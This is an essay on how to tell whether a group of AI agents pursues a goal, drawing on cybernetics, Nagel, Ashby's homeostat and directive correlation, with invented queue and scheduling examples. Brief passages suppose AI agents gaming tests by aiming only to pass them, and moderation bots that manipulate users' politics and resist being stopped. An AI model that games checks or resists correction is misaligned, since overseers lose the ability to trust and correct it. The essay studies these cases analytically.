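# How to Tell Whether a Group of AI Systems Pursues a Goal

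## What it means for many AI systems to pursue one goal

A group is usually said to pursue a goal when its members' combined behavior is directed at some result and changes as needed to reach it. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether ant colonies, companies, markets and countries fit that description. Groups of AI systems are a new case. Many AI systems now work in teams or alongside one another, and their combined behavior can look purposeful whether or not anyone gave the group a purpose.

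An AI agent, as most people now use the term, is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) inside software that lets it act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that makes something an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. A model that answers a single prompt and stops is not an agent, because it has no loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars have such a loop, but they act within a much narrower range. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and concede that the line is not always clear.

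A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. They may do this through messages, calls from one program to another, or files that one agent writes and another reads. Ten running copies of the same agent count as ten agents, since each works from its own context.

A collective is any set of AI systems, with or without people, that we consider as a single candidate for having a goal. Calling a set a collective doesn't imply that it has one. For example, we can call ten help-desk agents and their two human supervisors a collective in order to ask whether the twelve together pursue a goal. Each agent or person in a collective is a member.

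An outcome is a state that the collective's behavior brings about, whether or not anything aims at it. Commuters reliably produce a traffic jam at half past eight every weekday, but none of them wants one, and if the road were widened, nobody would try to bring the jam back. By contrast, something is goal-directed when it acts to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. This does not require consciousness. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to mean only that an agent produces outputs we would associate with planning if they came from a person, and "pursuing a goal" can be used in the same limited sense.

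### Own goals, the same goal, a group's goal

The sentence "these agents are pursuing a goal" has at least three readings, and ordinary English does not mark the difference.

Saying that a group of AI systems pursues a goal may mean that each member pursues a goal of its own. For example, a hundred shopping assistants might each buy for a different customer. They may get in one another's way or help one another by accident, but they have a hundred separate goals.

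It may also mean that every member separately pursues the same goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents in a financial market that all try to maximize their own profit. Their goals fit the same description, but each agent seeks profit only for itself. Hammond and colleagues would call such preferences symmetric, as when two agents compete for a prize that only one can win. They contrast this with identical preferences, as when two agents on a team win the prize together or not at all.

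The members of a group can have identical preferences without the group having a goal. Suppose ten people all want the same bill to pass, and each writes to a legislator. If one of them forgets, none of the others writes a second letter to make up for it.

On the remaining reading, the group itself pursues the goal, meaning that its members' combined behavior changes as needed to bring about the outcome. Lee and colleagues put a software-writing system in this class because its planner, executor and reviewer do different jobs for one collective goal, and the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole system. This classification is based on the system's design and identifies its purpose. It doesn't establish whether the planner and executor would find another way to catch errors if the reviewer dropped out. A system with the same division of roles could fail as soon as one member dropped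 out.

A group can pursue a goal that none of its members pursues. Actor-critic systems are a small example from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. One part, the actor, picks the actions that another part, the critic, scores highly. The critic tries only to make its scores match the reward that follows. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that neither part is maximizing the reward, yet the pair seems to pursue it. Hammond and colleagues similarly note that it may be unreasonable to treat one termite as having the goal of building a mound, even though that goal predicts the colony's behavior well.

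A group can have a goal while its members also have their own goals. Hammond and colleagues note that two players on a sports team both want to win the match, and each may also care who scores the winning point.

### Goals that people assign and goals that nobody assigned

Where a goal came from is separate from who pursues it. People often assign goals to AI systems through a prompt, a training reward or the design of a workflow. A large recent example is the September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some that would end in a proof that flows stay smooth and others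 that would end in a disproof. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, found that a flow can break down. This took about 88 hours from when the first agents started, and 2.7 million messages between agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

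That collective's purpose is easy to identify, but it is harder to tell which part of the collective pursued it. After a different set of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new result. Later the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. So people did a fair share of the adjusting that marks behavior as goal-directed. Whether the collective adjusted itself or was steered from outside depends on whether those people count as members. The goal also depends on whether one looks at a single group or the whole effort. Each group worked on one side of the question, and only the effort as a whole had the goal of settling it either way.

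Hammond and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which a group of AI systems might pursue a goal that nobody assigned. Moderation bots on a big social network each have a narrow instruction, such as raising engagement or filtering out content that users dislike. Together, the bots might subtly but systematically push users' political views in one direction, although no instruction mentions politics. Deciding whether that push is a goal or only an outcome requires a criterion.

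Reid and colleagues list "emergent collective agency" among the ways multi-agent systems fail, and define it as populations of agents showing new collective capabilities or goals that no single agent has. This definition also covers some goals that someone assigned. If a manager splits a task among five agents and tells each agent only its own step, no single agent has the goal of the whole task, but the manager still assigned it. A safety team would worry much less about this case than about the moderation bots.

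It is uncertain how often groups of AI systems pursue goals that no one assigned them. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among language-model agents, though they could cite simpler systems, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central coordination. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues could cite several experiments with populations of language-model agents. However, the companies they consulted still rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools where a lead agent assigns sub-tasks to other agents. Agents in the same company were more likely to interact incidentally, through shared documents, calendars and code.

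### Why the answer matters

Which reading we accept affects what we should expect when a member leaves. If a profit-seeking trader leaves a market, the others carry on trading for themselves, and anyone who fills the gap does so because it is profitable. If a coding team really does pursue working software and loses its reviewer, another member should start checking the code. The reading also affects what we should expect from retraining. An engineer who retrains only the actor in an actor-critic system should expect the old behavior to return, because the critic's scores still track the old reward. To change what the pair pursues, the engineer has to change the reward that the critic learns to predict.

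Whether a group pursues a goal also affects which systems need correcting. If the members act separately, correcting the ones that misbehave is enough, but if the group pursues the goal, the others may make up for whatever a corrected member stops doing. Reid and colleagues describe harms that have no decisive step and result from many individually reasonable actions, and they conclude that governance has to target the system of interacting agents. Legal liability can also be hard to assign, because it often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues observe that even when it is clear who answers for each agent, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility for a harm that several agents produced. One remedy is to give a single agent authority over the outcome, so that there is an agent to correct. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of cooperative teams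 whose members each had alignment training, supports this as a way to prevent diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Someone who wrongly believes that a group goal exists, however, may spend a long time looking for a plan that no one made.

### A queue that stays near 100

A small invented example shows the difficulty. Ten agents take jobs from a shared queue. Each agent finishes 5 jobs an hour, 50 new jobs arrive every hour, and about 100 jobs are waiting whenever anyone checks.

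The balanced rates do not explain why the queue stays near 100 jobs. Fifty in and fifty out per hour would also keep a queue of 20 at 20 and a queue of 3,000 at 3,000. Real arrivals are also uneven. If arrivals and completions varied randomly and independently with these averages (as Poisson processes, the standard model for such counts), the queue would typically drift by about 10 jobs in an hour and by about 100 over a hundred hours, enough to empty or double it. Something must therefore be bringing the queue back toward 100.

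At least three explanations fit. Suppose a busy spell has pushed the queue up to 120.

- Something upstream throttles arrivals. It lets in 40 jobs an hour instead of 50, while the agents go on clearing 50 between them, exactly as before.
- Each agent speeds up on its own when the queue is long. Every agent reads the queue length, and at 120 each clears 6 jobs an hour, which makes 60. No agent takes any notice of the other nine.
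- The agents divide the work by messages. Two agents report that they have spare capacity and take on 10 jobs an hour each, the other eight stay at 5, and the total is again 60.

In all three cases, the queue starts to fall by 10 jobs an hour. Someone with only a record of the queue's length could not tell the cases apart, but they might be able to if they removed agents or cut off the agents' messages.

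The explanations support very different claims about goals. If the throttle explains the steady 100, the agents' goals have nothing to do with it. They could be finishing whatever job is in front of them, and if anything aims at 100, it is outside the ten. If the agents speed up separately, each is most likely pursuing a shorter queue, though some theories of regulation would still count the ten together as a regulator. The messages are the strongest evidence of a group goal, but they do not prove one, because agents can use messages to agree on a fixed rota and then stick to it while the queue doubles.

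It is also unclear in all three cases whether someone assigned the number. An operator may have typed 100 into a settings file, or the throttle may just be customers who see a long queue and go elsewhere, which happens to keep the queue at 100.

Those customers raise the first of two questions to ask about every criterion for group goals, which is whether it excludes systems that merely settle into a stable state. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal, and the queue with the impatient customers is much like the marble. People disagree about where to draw the line, and some definitions are quite strict. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) requires that a system act toward an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. This definition excludes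 even a thermostat, which reacts to temperature by a fixed rule.

The other question is whether the criterion identifies which goal the collective pursues. A test for having a goal is easy to pass if any goal counts. Jørgensen and colleagues note that one can model anything as an agent with a constant utility, meaning one that is equally satisfied by every result. Such a model's predictions are never false, but they are also uninformative. The queue has a milder form of this problem. With 100 jobs waiting and 50 cleared each hour, a new job waits about two hours. So the agents might be keeping 100 jobs in the queue, keeping the wait at two hours, or just making sure that none of the ten agents ever runs out of work. On an ordinary day these goals look identical. If arrivals doubled and the agents kept up, a two-hour wait would mean 200 jobs in the queue rather than 100.

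## Reaching the same outcome from different starts and past obstacles

An observer can try to identify a goal from behavior alone, without knowing what a system is made of or who built it. The idea dates from early cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the system has a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that steers toward a ship fits this description, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way but have no final position to reach.

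Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, so they also picked out a narrower class of behavior that depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. For example, a homing torpedo turns left when the ship is to its left. A snake's strike at a frog has no such feedback, because it is probably over before a signal from the snake's eyes could change it.

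Later philosophers described the behavior itself more closely. The two most relevant here are R. B. Braithwaite, who wrote on it in the 1940s and 1950s, and Ernest Nagel, whose main works on it appeared in 1961 and 1977.

### Equifinality, persistence and counterfactual sensitivity

A system shows equifinality with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Braithwaite and Nagel called this plasticity. A system shows persistence if it compensates for internal or external disturbances in ways that keep it on course for the outcome. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Persistence holds only within a certain range of disturbances. For example, a falcon will fly around a tree to reach its prey, but it can't fly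 through a wall.

Nagel's standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90%. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks, its blood becomes more dilute, and the rates of removal and release both change to bring the water content back down. When it sweats, they change the other way. The blood returns to 90% from above and from below, which is equifinality. The changes in the two rates are persistence, since without them a long drink would leave the blood too dilute.

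A system is counterfactually sensitive to an outcome if it would have behaved differently had the outcome required it. If the animal had drunk half as much, its kidneys would have removed less water. Equifinality does not guarantee counterfactual sensitivity. For example, a script that wipes a server every night and reinstalls everything from a saved copy leaves the server in the same state whatever state it started in, but the script does exactly the same thing each time. If someone moved the saved copy to another folder, the script would still look in the old folder and fail. Causal definitions of an agent also rely on counterfactual sensitivity.

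Together, Braithwaite's and Nagel's ideas imply that a system is goal-directed toward an outcome if it shows equifinality and persistence with respect to that outcome. This account doesn't require a mind or a designer. Tugby notes that a system could acquire a goal by accident, and that a designer's intentions don't determine what the goal is. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon that is organized to kill innocent people, against its designer's wishes. The account is attractive for groups of AI systems because an investigator could use it to look for goals that nobody assigned. But by this account a marble in a bowl is also goal-directed, and Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases.

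### Systems that aim and miss

Many systems pursue goals they never reach. A salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and overshoots by more, until it misses altogether. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. These systems do not reach the outcome from any start. For this reason, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories.

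Dropping the requirement of success creates another problem, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1963. When a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits trying to catch a bird just as well as trying to catch a mouse, even though we would like to say it is trying to catch a mouse. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. The same difficulty arises with the queue that might be staying at 100 jobs or at a two-hour wait, but the cat's case is worse because there is no result to help identify the goal.

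Counterfactuals look like the natural repair. On this view, the cat is after a mouse if it would catch one that came out of the hole, adjusting its movements as necessary. Tugby thinks this is the best option for anyone who wants to define goals purely in terms of behavior, but argues that it runs into counterexamples:

- Suppose that the cat's owner would hand it some salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared. The cat would take the salmon and ignore the mouse, although until then it really was waiting for a mouse.
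- Suppose that a bird of prey hunts where shadows always confuse it, so that it only wounds its prey. It would wound rather than kill every time, but it is trying to kill.
- The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the repair gives it a goal that it did not have when it crouched.

A defender can deal with the salmon by requiring that the cat's state of mind stay the same until the hunt is over, but this does not help with the shadows, which are outside the bird. The defender could also require that there be no obstacles, but would then have to define "obstacle". A complete list would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition becomes empty, because even a brick would catch a mouse unless something prevented it.

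Philosophers have met much the same difficulties in trying to define dispositions such as fragility, and Tugby suggests a similar solution. Goal-directedness may be a real property of a system, and the counterfactuals only signs of it. A sugar cube that never touches water is still soluble, and a cat that never meets a mouse may still be hunting one. Tugby concedes that this view may not cover goals that are impossible to achieve, and does not claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition must fail.

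For practical testing, I'd expect much less to hang on this dispute.

 

The definition becomes empty only because it has to cover every possible obstacle. If an experimenter names particular obstacles in advance, such as a network outage of under an hour, the prediction that the system will get past them can turn out false. But a false prediction doesn't prove that the system had no goal, because, as Tugby's cases show, a system can lose its goal or fail to reach it once the test begins.

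### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set the search for a definition aside and measured how goal-directed a system is. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so if it moved at random. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every move was toward the goal.

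Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer the path gets as the starting point moves further away. If S is the slope of that relationship, plasticity is Q = 1/S, and a system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. They had good reason not to record only whether the system arrives, because even a random walker eventually reaches any given point on a line or a flat surface without barriers. Equifinality in the philosophers' sense is therefore easy to achieve, given enough time.

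The researchers tried the measures on bacteria and on a person. The bacteria, *E. coli*, swam in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. Over most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04, meaning that about 52% of their moves were toward higher concentrations. Their plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers set the finish line.

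In 40 runs, the person moved one finger along a grid to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Between one and two grid units from the source, 89 of 136 moves were toward it. Random movement would have been toward it 38% of the time, so persistence was 0.44. Plasticity was only about 0.18, because the person wandered a lot before feeling any heat.

Lee and McShea warn against comparing the bacteria with the person because the two settings were so different. They emphasize instead that a system can score high on one measure and low on the other. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse, which suggests that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components.

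Researchers have to choose the goal before they can calculate anything, so the measures do not solve the problem of multiple goals. They do not fully solve the problem of failure either, because Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from the bacteria that reached the finish line. The formulas also treat every path as independent of the others, so they miss any influence the bacteria had on one another. An investigator studying a collective may want to know about exactly that influence.

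### Facts, projections and mistakes

Goals may be hard to identify because observers supply them. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) considers whether goals are objective facts, projections of human psychology onto nature, or useful fictions. The processes that biologists have called goal-directed range from a tadpole's growth into a frog to a salmon's migration, and explaining how one works does not help explain another. They may have little in common except that they seem purposeful to us, and psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

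Okasha thinks behavior alone is not enough to determine a system's goal. If goals are objective facts, the best candidate for what makes them so is an internal state that represents the goal and helps cause the behavior. This state need not be conscious. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed systems turn out not to share anything like this, they do not form a real category in nature.

It can still be useful to describe something as having a goal. Biologists often treat an animal as if it were trying to survive and reproduce, and Okasha argues that this works as long as the animal has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits serve the same end. An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks this unity. It looks for food by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass, where a sheep may eat it and pass the parasite on. Something similar could happen in a company if its billing agent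 kept reversing the discounts its sales agent granted. Each agent may have a clear goal, but there is no good answer to what the two are trying to do together.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, propose a different mark of goal-directedness, that the behavior can be correct or mistaken. Their main example is blood clotting, which can happen too late, too much or in the wrong place, whereas a river cannot flow to the sea too early or in the wrong way. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injuries indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a torn blood vessel exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. A fatty deposit in an artery can present the same marker when there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

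On Hill and colleagues' account, the goal of clotting is to prevent blood loss, and a clot that blocks an artery that has fatty deposits in it is a mistake. Someone who went only by results might conclude that blocking such arteries is another goal of clotting. The account helps with the objection from failure, but it requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. In their main examples, the standard comes from what an organism needs to survive. They also apply the account to colonies and populations, but a group of AI agents may have no survival needs. If we took the standard from the operator's instructions, we would find only goals that someone assigned.

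Hill and colleagues also describe standards inside an animal. A young zebra finch learns its father's song by practicing it thousands of times, and certain cells in its brain become more active as its attempts get closer to the song. An AI collective might have a similar standard if its members checked their joint work against a reference and corrected it when it fell short.

### Starts, obstacles and failures in a group of AI agents

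The starting point of a group of AI agents includes its prompt, the existing files, the information each member has, and how the work is divided. To test for equifinality, an experimenter could give the key document to a different agent, or start the group on a half-finished project. Running the same group again on the same task is a weaker test. The group may well take a different route because language models generate text partly at random, but it will not have had to adapt to different starting conditions.

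Something counts as an obstacle only if it would prevent the outcome unless the group adjusted. Suppose ten agents must write thirty reports, three each, and one agent crashes before writing any. Three reports will be missing unless the others take them on, so the crash is an obstacle. If each report had been assigned to two agents from the start, the other agents would still produce all thirty without adjusting, so the group would not have shown persistence.

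When a website is down and one agent keeps retrying, the persistence is that agent's own. The group shows persistence when its members' combined behavior makes up for the problem, even if they exchange no messages. Bedau points out that the kidneys and the muscles do not coordinate with each other, since each responds only to the amount of water in the blood, but Nagel still counts the whole system as goal-directed. By the same reasoning, ten agents that each work faster when a shared queue is long would together be goal-directed toward a short queue.

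If something upstream limits arrivals instead, the ten agents do not qualify, because they never adjust. The account rules out this explanation for the steady queue, but it does not distinguish agents that speed up separately from agents that divide the work by sending messages. Lee and McShea's formula would not help, because it would give three identical records of the queue's length the same persistence score.

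Failure is the hardest of the three to interpret. Suppose ten agents look after a website that needs 100 servers and has 90. Each agent sees that 10 are missing and starts 10, which makes 190. Each then sees 90 too many and tries to shut down 90, so together they shut down all 190. Both changes leave the number further from 100 than before, so the persistence score is −1, which Lee and McShea would read as random movement. But the changes are not random, because the agents add servers when there are too few and remove them when there are too many. If the site needed 150 servers, they would add below 150 and remove above it. Each agent is clearly aiming at the right number. It is much less clear that the group is, since any one agent would have reached 100 alone.

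The test itself can make a group stop pursuing a goal. If a lead agent ends the run at the first error message, an experimenter who introduces errors will see no persistence, even if the group had been working steadily toward a result.

A group's goal can be uncertain even when the group succeeds. A team of coding agents that stops when all the automated tests pass may be aiming for working software and using the tests to check for it, or it may be aiming only to pass the tests. An experimenter could alter one test so that it passes faulty code. If the agents notice the fault and repair both the code and the test, working software is more likely to be their goal. If they stop as soon as the test passes, they may have been aiming only to pass the tests, or they may have been aiming for working software and wrongly assumed that passing the tests meant the software worked.

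## Regulation: homeostasis, ultrastability and directive correlation

A marble in a bowl shows equifinality and persistence. Bedau quotes Nagel's admission that almost every process that restores a settled state meets these two criteria, which would make "goal-directed" a useless label.

We could say instead that a system has a goal when someone is interested in the state it returns to. Bedau rejects this because species that nobody has discovered still have goals, and because caring where a marble stops doesn't give the marble a goal. Other answers look at how a system returns to that state, and several of them came from the study of regulation.

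### Homeostasis and essential variables

Homeostasis means keeping a variable within limits despite disturbances. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who recognized that life depends on a nearly constant internal environment. Walter Cannon later coined the word.

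The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a theory of learning on this idea in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An organism's essential variables, such as its body temperature, are those it must keep within limits to survive. A kitten that has never seen a fire may walk almost into it or spit at it, but later it lies near the fire where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby counted this as adaptation because the new behavior keeps the kitten's essential variables within their limits.

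Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby's book contains at least part of an answer, which is that an animal must start changing its behavior at a limit it reaches before the lethal one.

An operator usually sets the limits for a group of AI agents. For example, the operator might have the software halt a team that has spent its budget. The budget is then essential to the team in one sense, but this doesn't tell us whether the agents spend less as the money runs low.

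Homeostasis alone does not exclude the marble, since a bowl also keeps a marble within limits.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat to show how a purely mechanical device could find its own way to regulate. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* dates its completion to March 1948. It has four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. The further a magnet swings from its center, the more current its unit sends to the other three, and this current pushes on their magnets. Each connection has a switch that sets which way the current pushes and a dial that sets how much of it gets through.

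The magnets therefore all act on one another. With some settings, when someone pushes one magnet aside, the others move in ways that push it back, and all four return to the center. With other settings, the others push it further out, and the magnets swing away faster and faster. So far the machine is much like a marble, which rolls back when pushed if it is inside a bowl, but rolls off if it is on top of an upside-down one.

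Ashby then added another feedback loop, which changes the wiring. When a magnet swings about 45° from the center, a relay closes and a rotary switch in that unit steps to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gives the unit's incoming connections a different set of values, which he took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet comes back. Four such switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 wirings. The machine steps through these wirings without calculating which will work, and stops at the first one that keeps the magnets from swinging too far. He called this property ultrastability, meaning that when regulation fails, the system changes how it responds until regulation works again.

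To test the machine, Ashby reversed connections by hand. In one run, a single unit fed its current back to itself. After the first reversal the magnet swung out, the switch moved one position, and the magnet came back. After the next reversal, three positions failed before a fourth worked.

In another run, Ashby connected three units in a ring. Unit 2 moved the same way as unit 1, unit 3 moved the same way as unit 2, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 the opposite way. If we write + for "same way" and − for "opposite way", the effect of a push after one trip around the ring is (+)(+)(−) = −, so the ring opposed the push. Ashby then reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3, which gave (+)(−)(−) = +. Any push now came back as a further push in the same direction, and the magnets swung out. The rotary switch stepped until it had reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which gave (−)(−)(−) = −, and the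 ring was stable again. The machine had restored stability by changing a different connection, without any part of it detecting which one Ashby had reversed.

If someone connects an autopilot to a plane's ailerons the wrong way round, it will respond to a small roll by increasing the roll until the plane turns over. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll, but only until the roll became large enough to start the rewiring.

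Ashby thought that living things work this way too. He cited the biologist H. S. Jennings's account of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that Jennings disturbed with a stream of colored particles. It bent to one side, then briefly reversed the water current that brought the particles, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. These responses usually came in the same order, so such a system needn't search at random as the homeostat does. A team of AI agents might work similarly if it reassigned its roles whenever a queue got too long and kept the first arrangement that shortened the queue.

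The marble is not ultrastable, because if its bowl is turned over, nothing turns it back. But a correctly wired autopilot is not ultrastable either, and many people would say that it has a goal in the limited sense. Ultrastability is therefore better treated as evidence of a goal than as a requirement for one. Whether a system counts as ultrastable also depends partly on which variables we observe. Ashby noted that if we include the positions of the four rotary switches, the homeostat is one machine with eight variables and a single fixed pattern of behavior, like any stable machine. It seems to change its behavior only if we observe the magnets alone.

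In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then rewired itself until it was stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, it became unstable again. Similarly, a group of agents that has adapted to a broken tool may start to fail when someone repairs the tool.

### Directive correlation

Ultrastability explains how a system might arrive at suitable responses. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) is about what makes a response suitable. He called the relation between suitable responses and their circumstances directive correlation.

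The definition starts from an earlier condition, c, which could have had any of several values. It affects both the circumstance that the system will meet, e(c), and the system's response, r(c). Response and circumstance are directively correlated with respect to an outcome, over a range of values of c, if

- r(c) and e(c) together bring about the outcome for every c in the range;
- a response that belongs to some other value, c′, would fail, so that r(c′) and e(c) together do not bring about the outcome;
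- response and circumstance could have varied independently, so that any of the responses could have occurred in any of the circumstances, and only their shared link to c matches them.

Conant and Ashby later described much the same structure using sets, with an airport as the example. Disturbances, which correspond to Sommerhoff's c, cause events in the system, such as changes in the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. The control tower is the regulator. The good outcomes are a subset of all possible outcomes, and effective regulation ensures that the actual outcome is in that subset.

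In an invented example, a shop emails a discount code to some of its customers at nine in the morning. Every thousand emails lead to 200 support requests between ten and eleven. At nine, a scheduling agent reads how many emails went out and arranges four support agents for each thousand. Each support agent can answer 50 requests an hour, so together they answer every request and none is idle.

| Emails sent (c) | Requests, e(c) | With 4 agents | With 8 agents | With 12 agents |
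|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | outcome reached | 4 agents idle | 8 agents idle |
| 2,000 | 400 | 200 unanswered | outcome reached | 4 agents idle |
| 3,000 | 600 | 400 unanswered | 200 unanswered | outcome reached |

The scheduler's responses are r(1,000) = 4, r(2,000) = 8 and r(3,000) = 12, so it reaches the outcome every time, and every mismatched pair fails. The number of agents could also have failed to match the number of requests. If the scheduler misread 1,000 as 3,000, it would arrange 12 agents for 200 requests. A shop that arranged 12 agents every day would reach the outcome after 3,000 emails, but there would be no directive correlation, because the number of agents would not depend on c. If the shop can run at most 40 agents, the correlation holds only up to 10,000 emails.

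The scheduler acts an hour before the first request arrives, so it has no error to correct. Directive correlation can still apply, which is an advantage over definitions that require negative feedback. The snake's strike also has no feedback, but the frog's starting position affects both where the frog will be a moment later and where the snake aims, so the strike can be directively correlated with catching the frog.

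### Is the marble excluded?

The marble meets every condition in Sommerhoff's definition except independence. A push c determines how far up the side the marble goes, e(c), and the force that then acts on it, r(c). That force always points back toward the bottom, while the force that results from the opposite push would, at the same position, drive the marble further out. But position and force could not have varied independently, because in a given bowl gravity always sends a marble on the left side back to the right.

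Nagel took the independence condition from Sommerhoff and added it to equifinality and persistence. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by spreading wider as the engine speeds up. With the governor disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the two match only because of how the engine is put together.

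Bedau argues that this doesn't work, partly because it is unclear which variables have to be independent. If any two variables that affect the system are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, since its length changes with temperature as well as gravity. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If those forces must also be coordinated, Nagel's own example of the kidneys and muscles does not qualify.

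Nagel's final version required disturbances and restoring forces to be independent except for the match that the system itself produces. Bedau replies that a bowl also produces such a match, between a marble's position and the force on it. Shattering the bowl ends that match, just as breaking a governed engine ends the match between the engine and its governor.

This is a good objection to Nagel's wording, but I think a stricter test survives it, which is whether an experimenter can change the response alone. In the shop, an experimenter can do this by giving the scheduler a false email count, without changing the scheduler, the support agents or the customers. The marble doesn't respond to a report of its position, so changing the force on it requires moving it, altering the bowl or adding another force. This test suits AI agents particularly well, because they respond to messages and readings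 that an experimenter can easily alter.

Bedau concludes that no condition of this kind will work, and that the marble has no goal because its behavior has no value. If the same marble and bowl were part of an animal's organ of balance, they would behave just as before, but their behavior would be good for the animal and would serve its goal of keeping upright. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient, and allows that an intended benefit may be enough to meet this condition. This requirement is awkward for goals that nobody assigned. If the moderation bots' push on users' political views was good for nobody, it could not be the group's goal, however hard the bots resisted every attempt to stop it.

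### Goals as attractors

Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, instead defines a goal as a kind of attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system tends toward and then stays in. The attractor must be far from equilibrium in the physicist's sense, meaning that the system needs a steady flow of energy or matter to remain there. A living cell needs such a flow, but a marble at the bottom of a bowl does not. Within the basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the attractor, the system makes up for disturbances automatically. This explains equifinality and persistence without any appeal to a mind.

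The restriction excludes the marble but allows a candle flame, which uses up wax and steadies itself after a draft. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that returning to an attractor is too weak a test for agency because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behavior. In their view, these differ in where the standard comes from. A thermostat's user sets its standard, while a cell's standard comes from its need to keep itself going.

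Heylighen's restriction may also exclude too much. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a simulation on a grid of cells. At each step, a cell's value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold their shape and glide across the grid. The team placed four creatures in ten environments with blind regions, from which the surrounding cells received no information. Each creature started from the center, facing each of 360 directions in turn.

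Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions, which could destroy them, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth died when it met one. Cool and colleagues then put a tiny blind spot at each point on each creature's body. A spot on the right made the creature turn left, and a spot on the left made it turn right. Creatures turned sharply only after losing their shape badly and taking a long time to regain it, and the spots that caused sharp turns were next to deadly ones. The creatures recovered their shape but not their direction, which the researchers call partial equifinality. A creature can travel in any direction without losing its shape, so it can recover by turning.

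These creatures compensate for disturbances, as Heylighen requires of a goal-directed system, but Lenia has no clear equivalent of energy, so his restriction excludes them. Cool and colleagues suggest placing all such systems on one scale according to how complex their attractors are. A marble in a bowl would be on the scale too. They leave open whether anyone can build a measure of goal-directedness this way.

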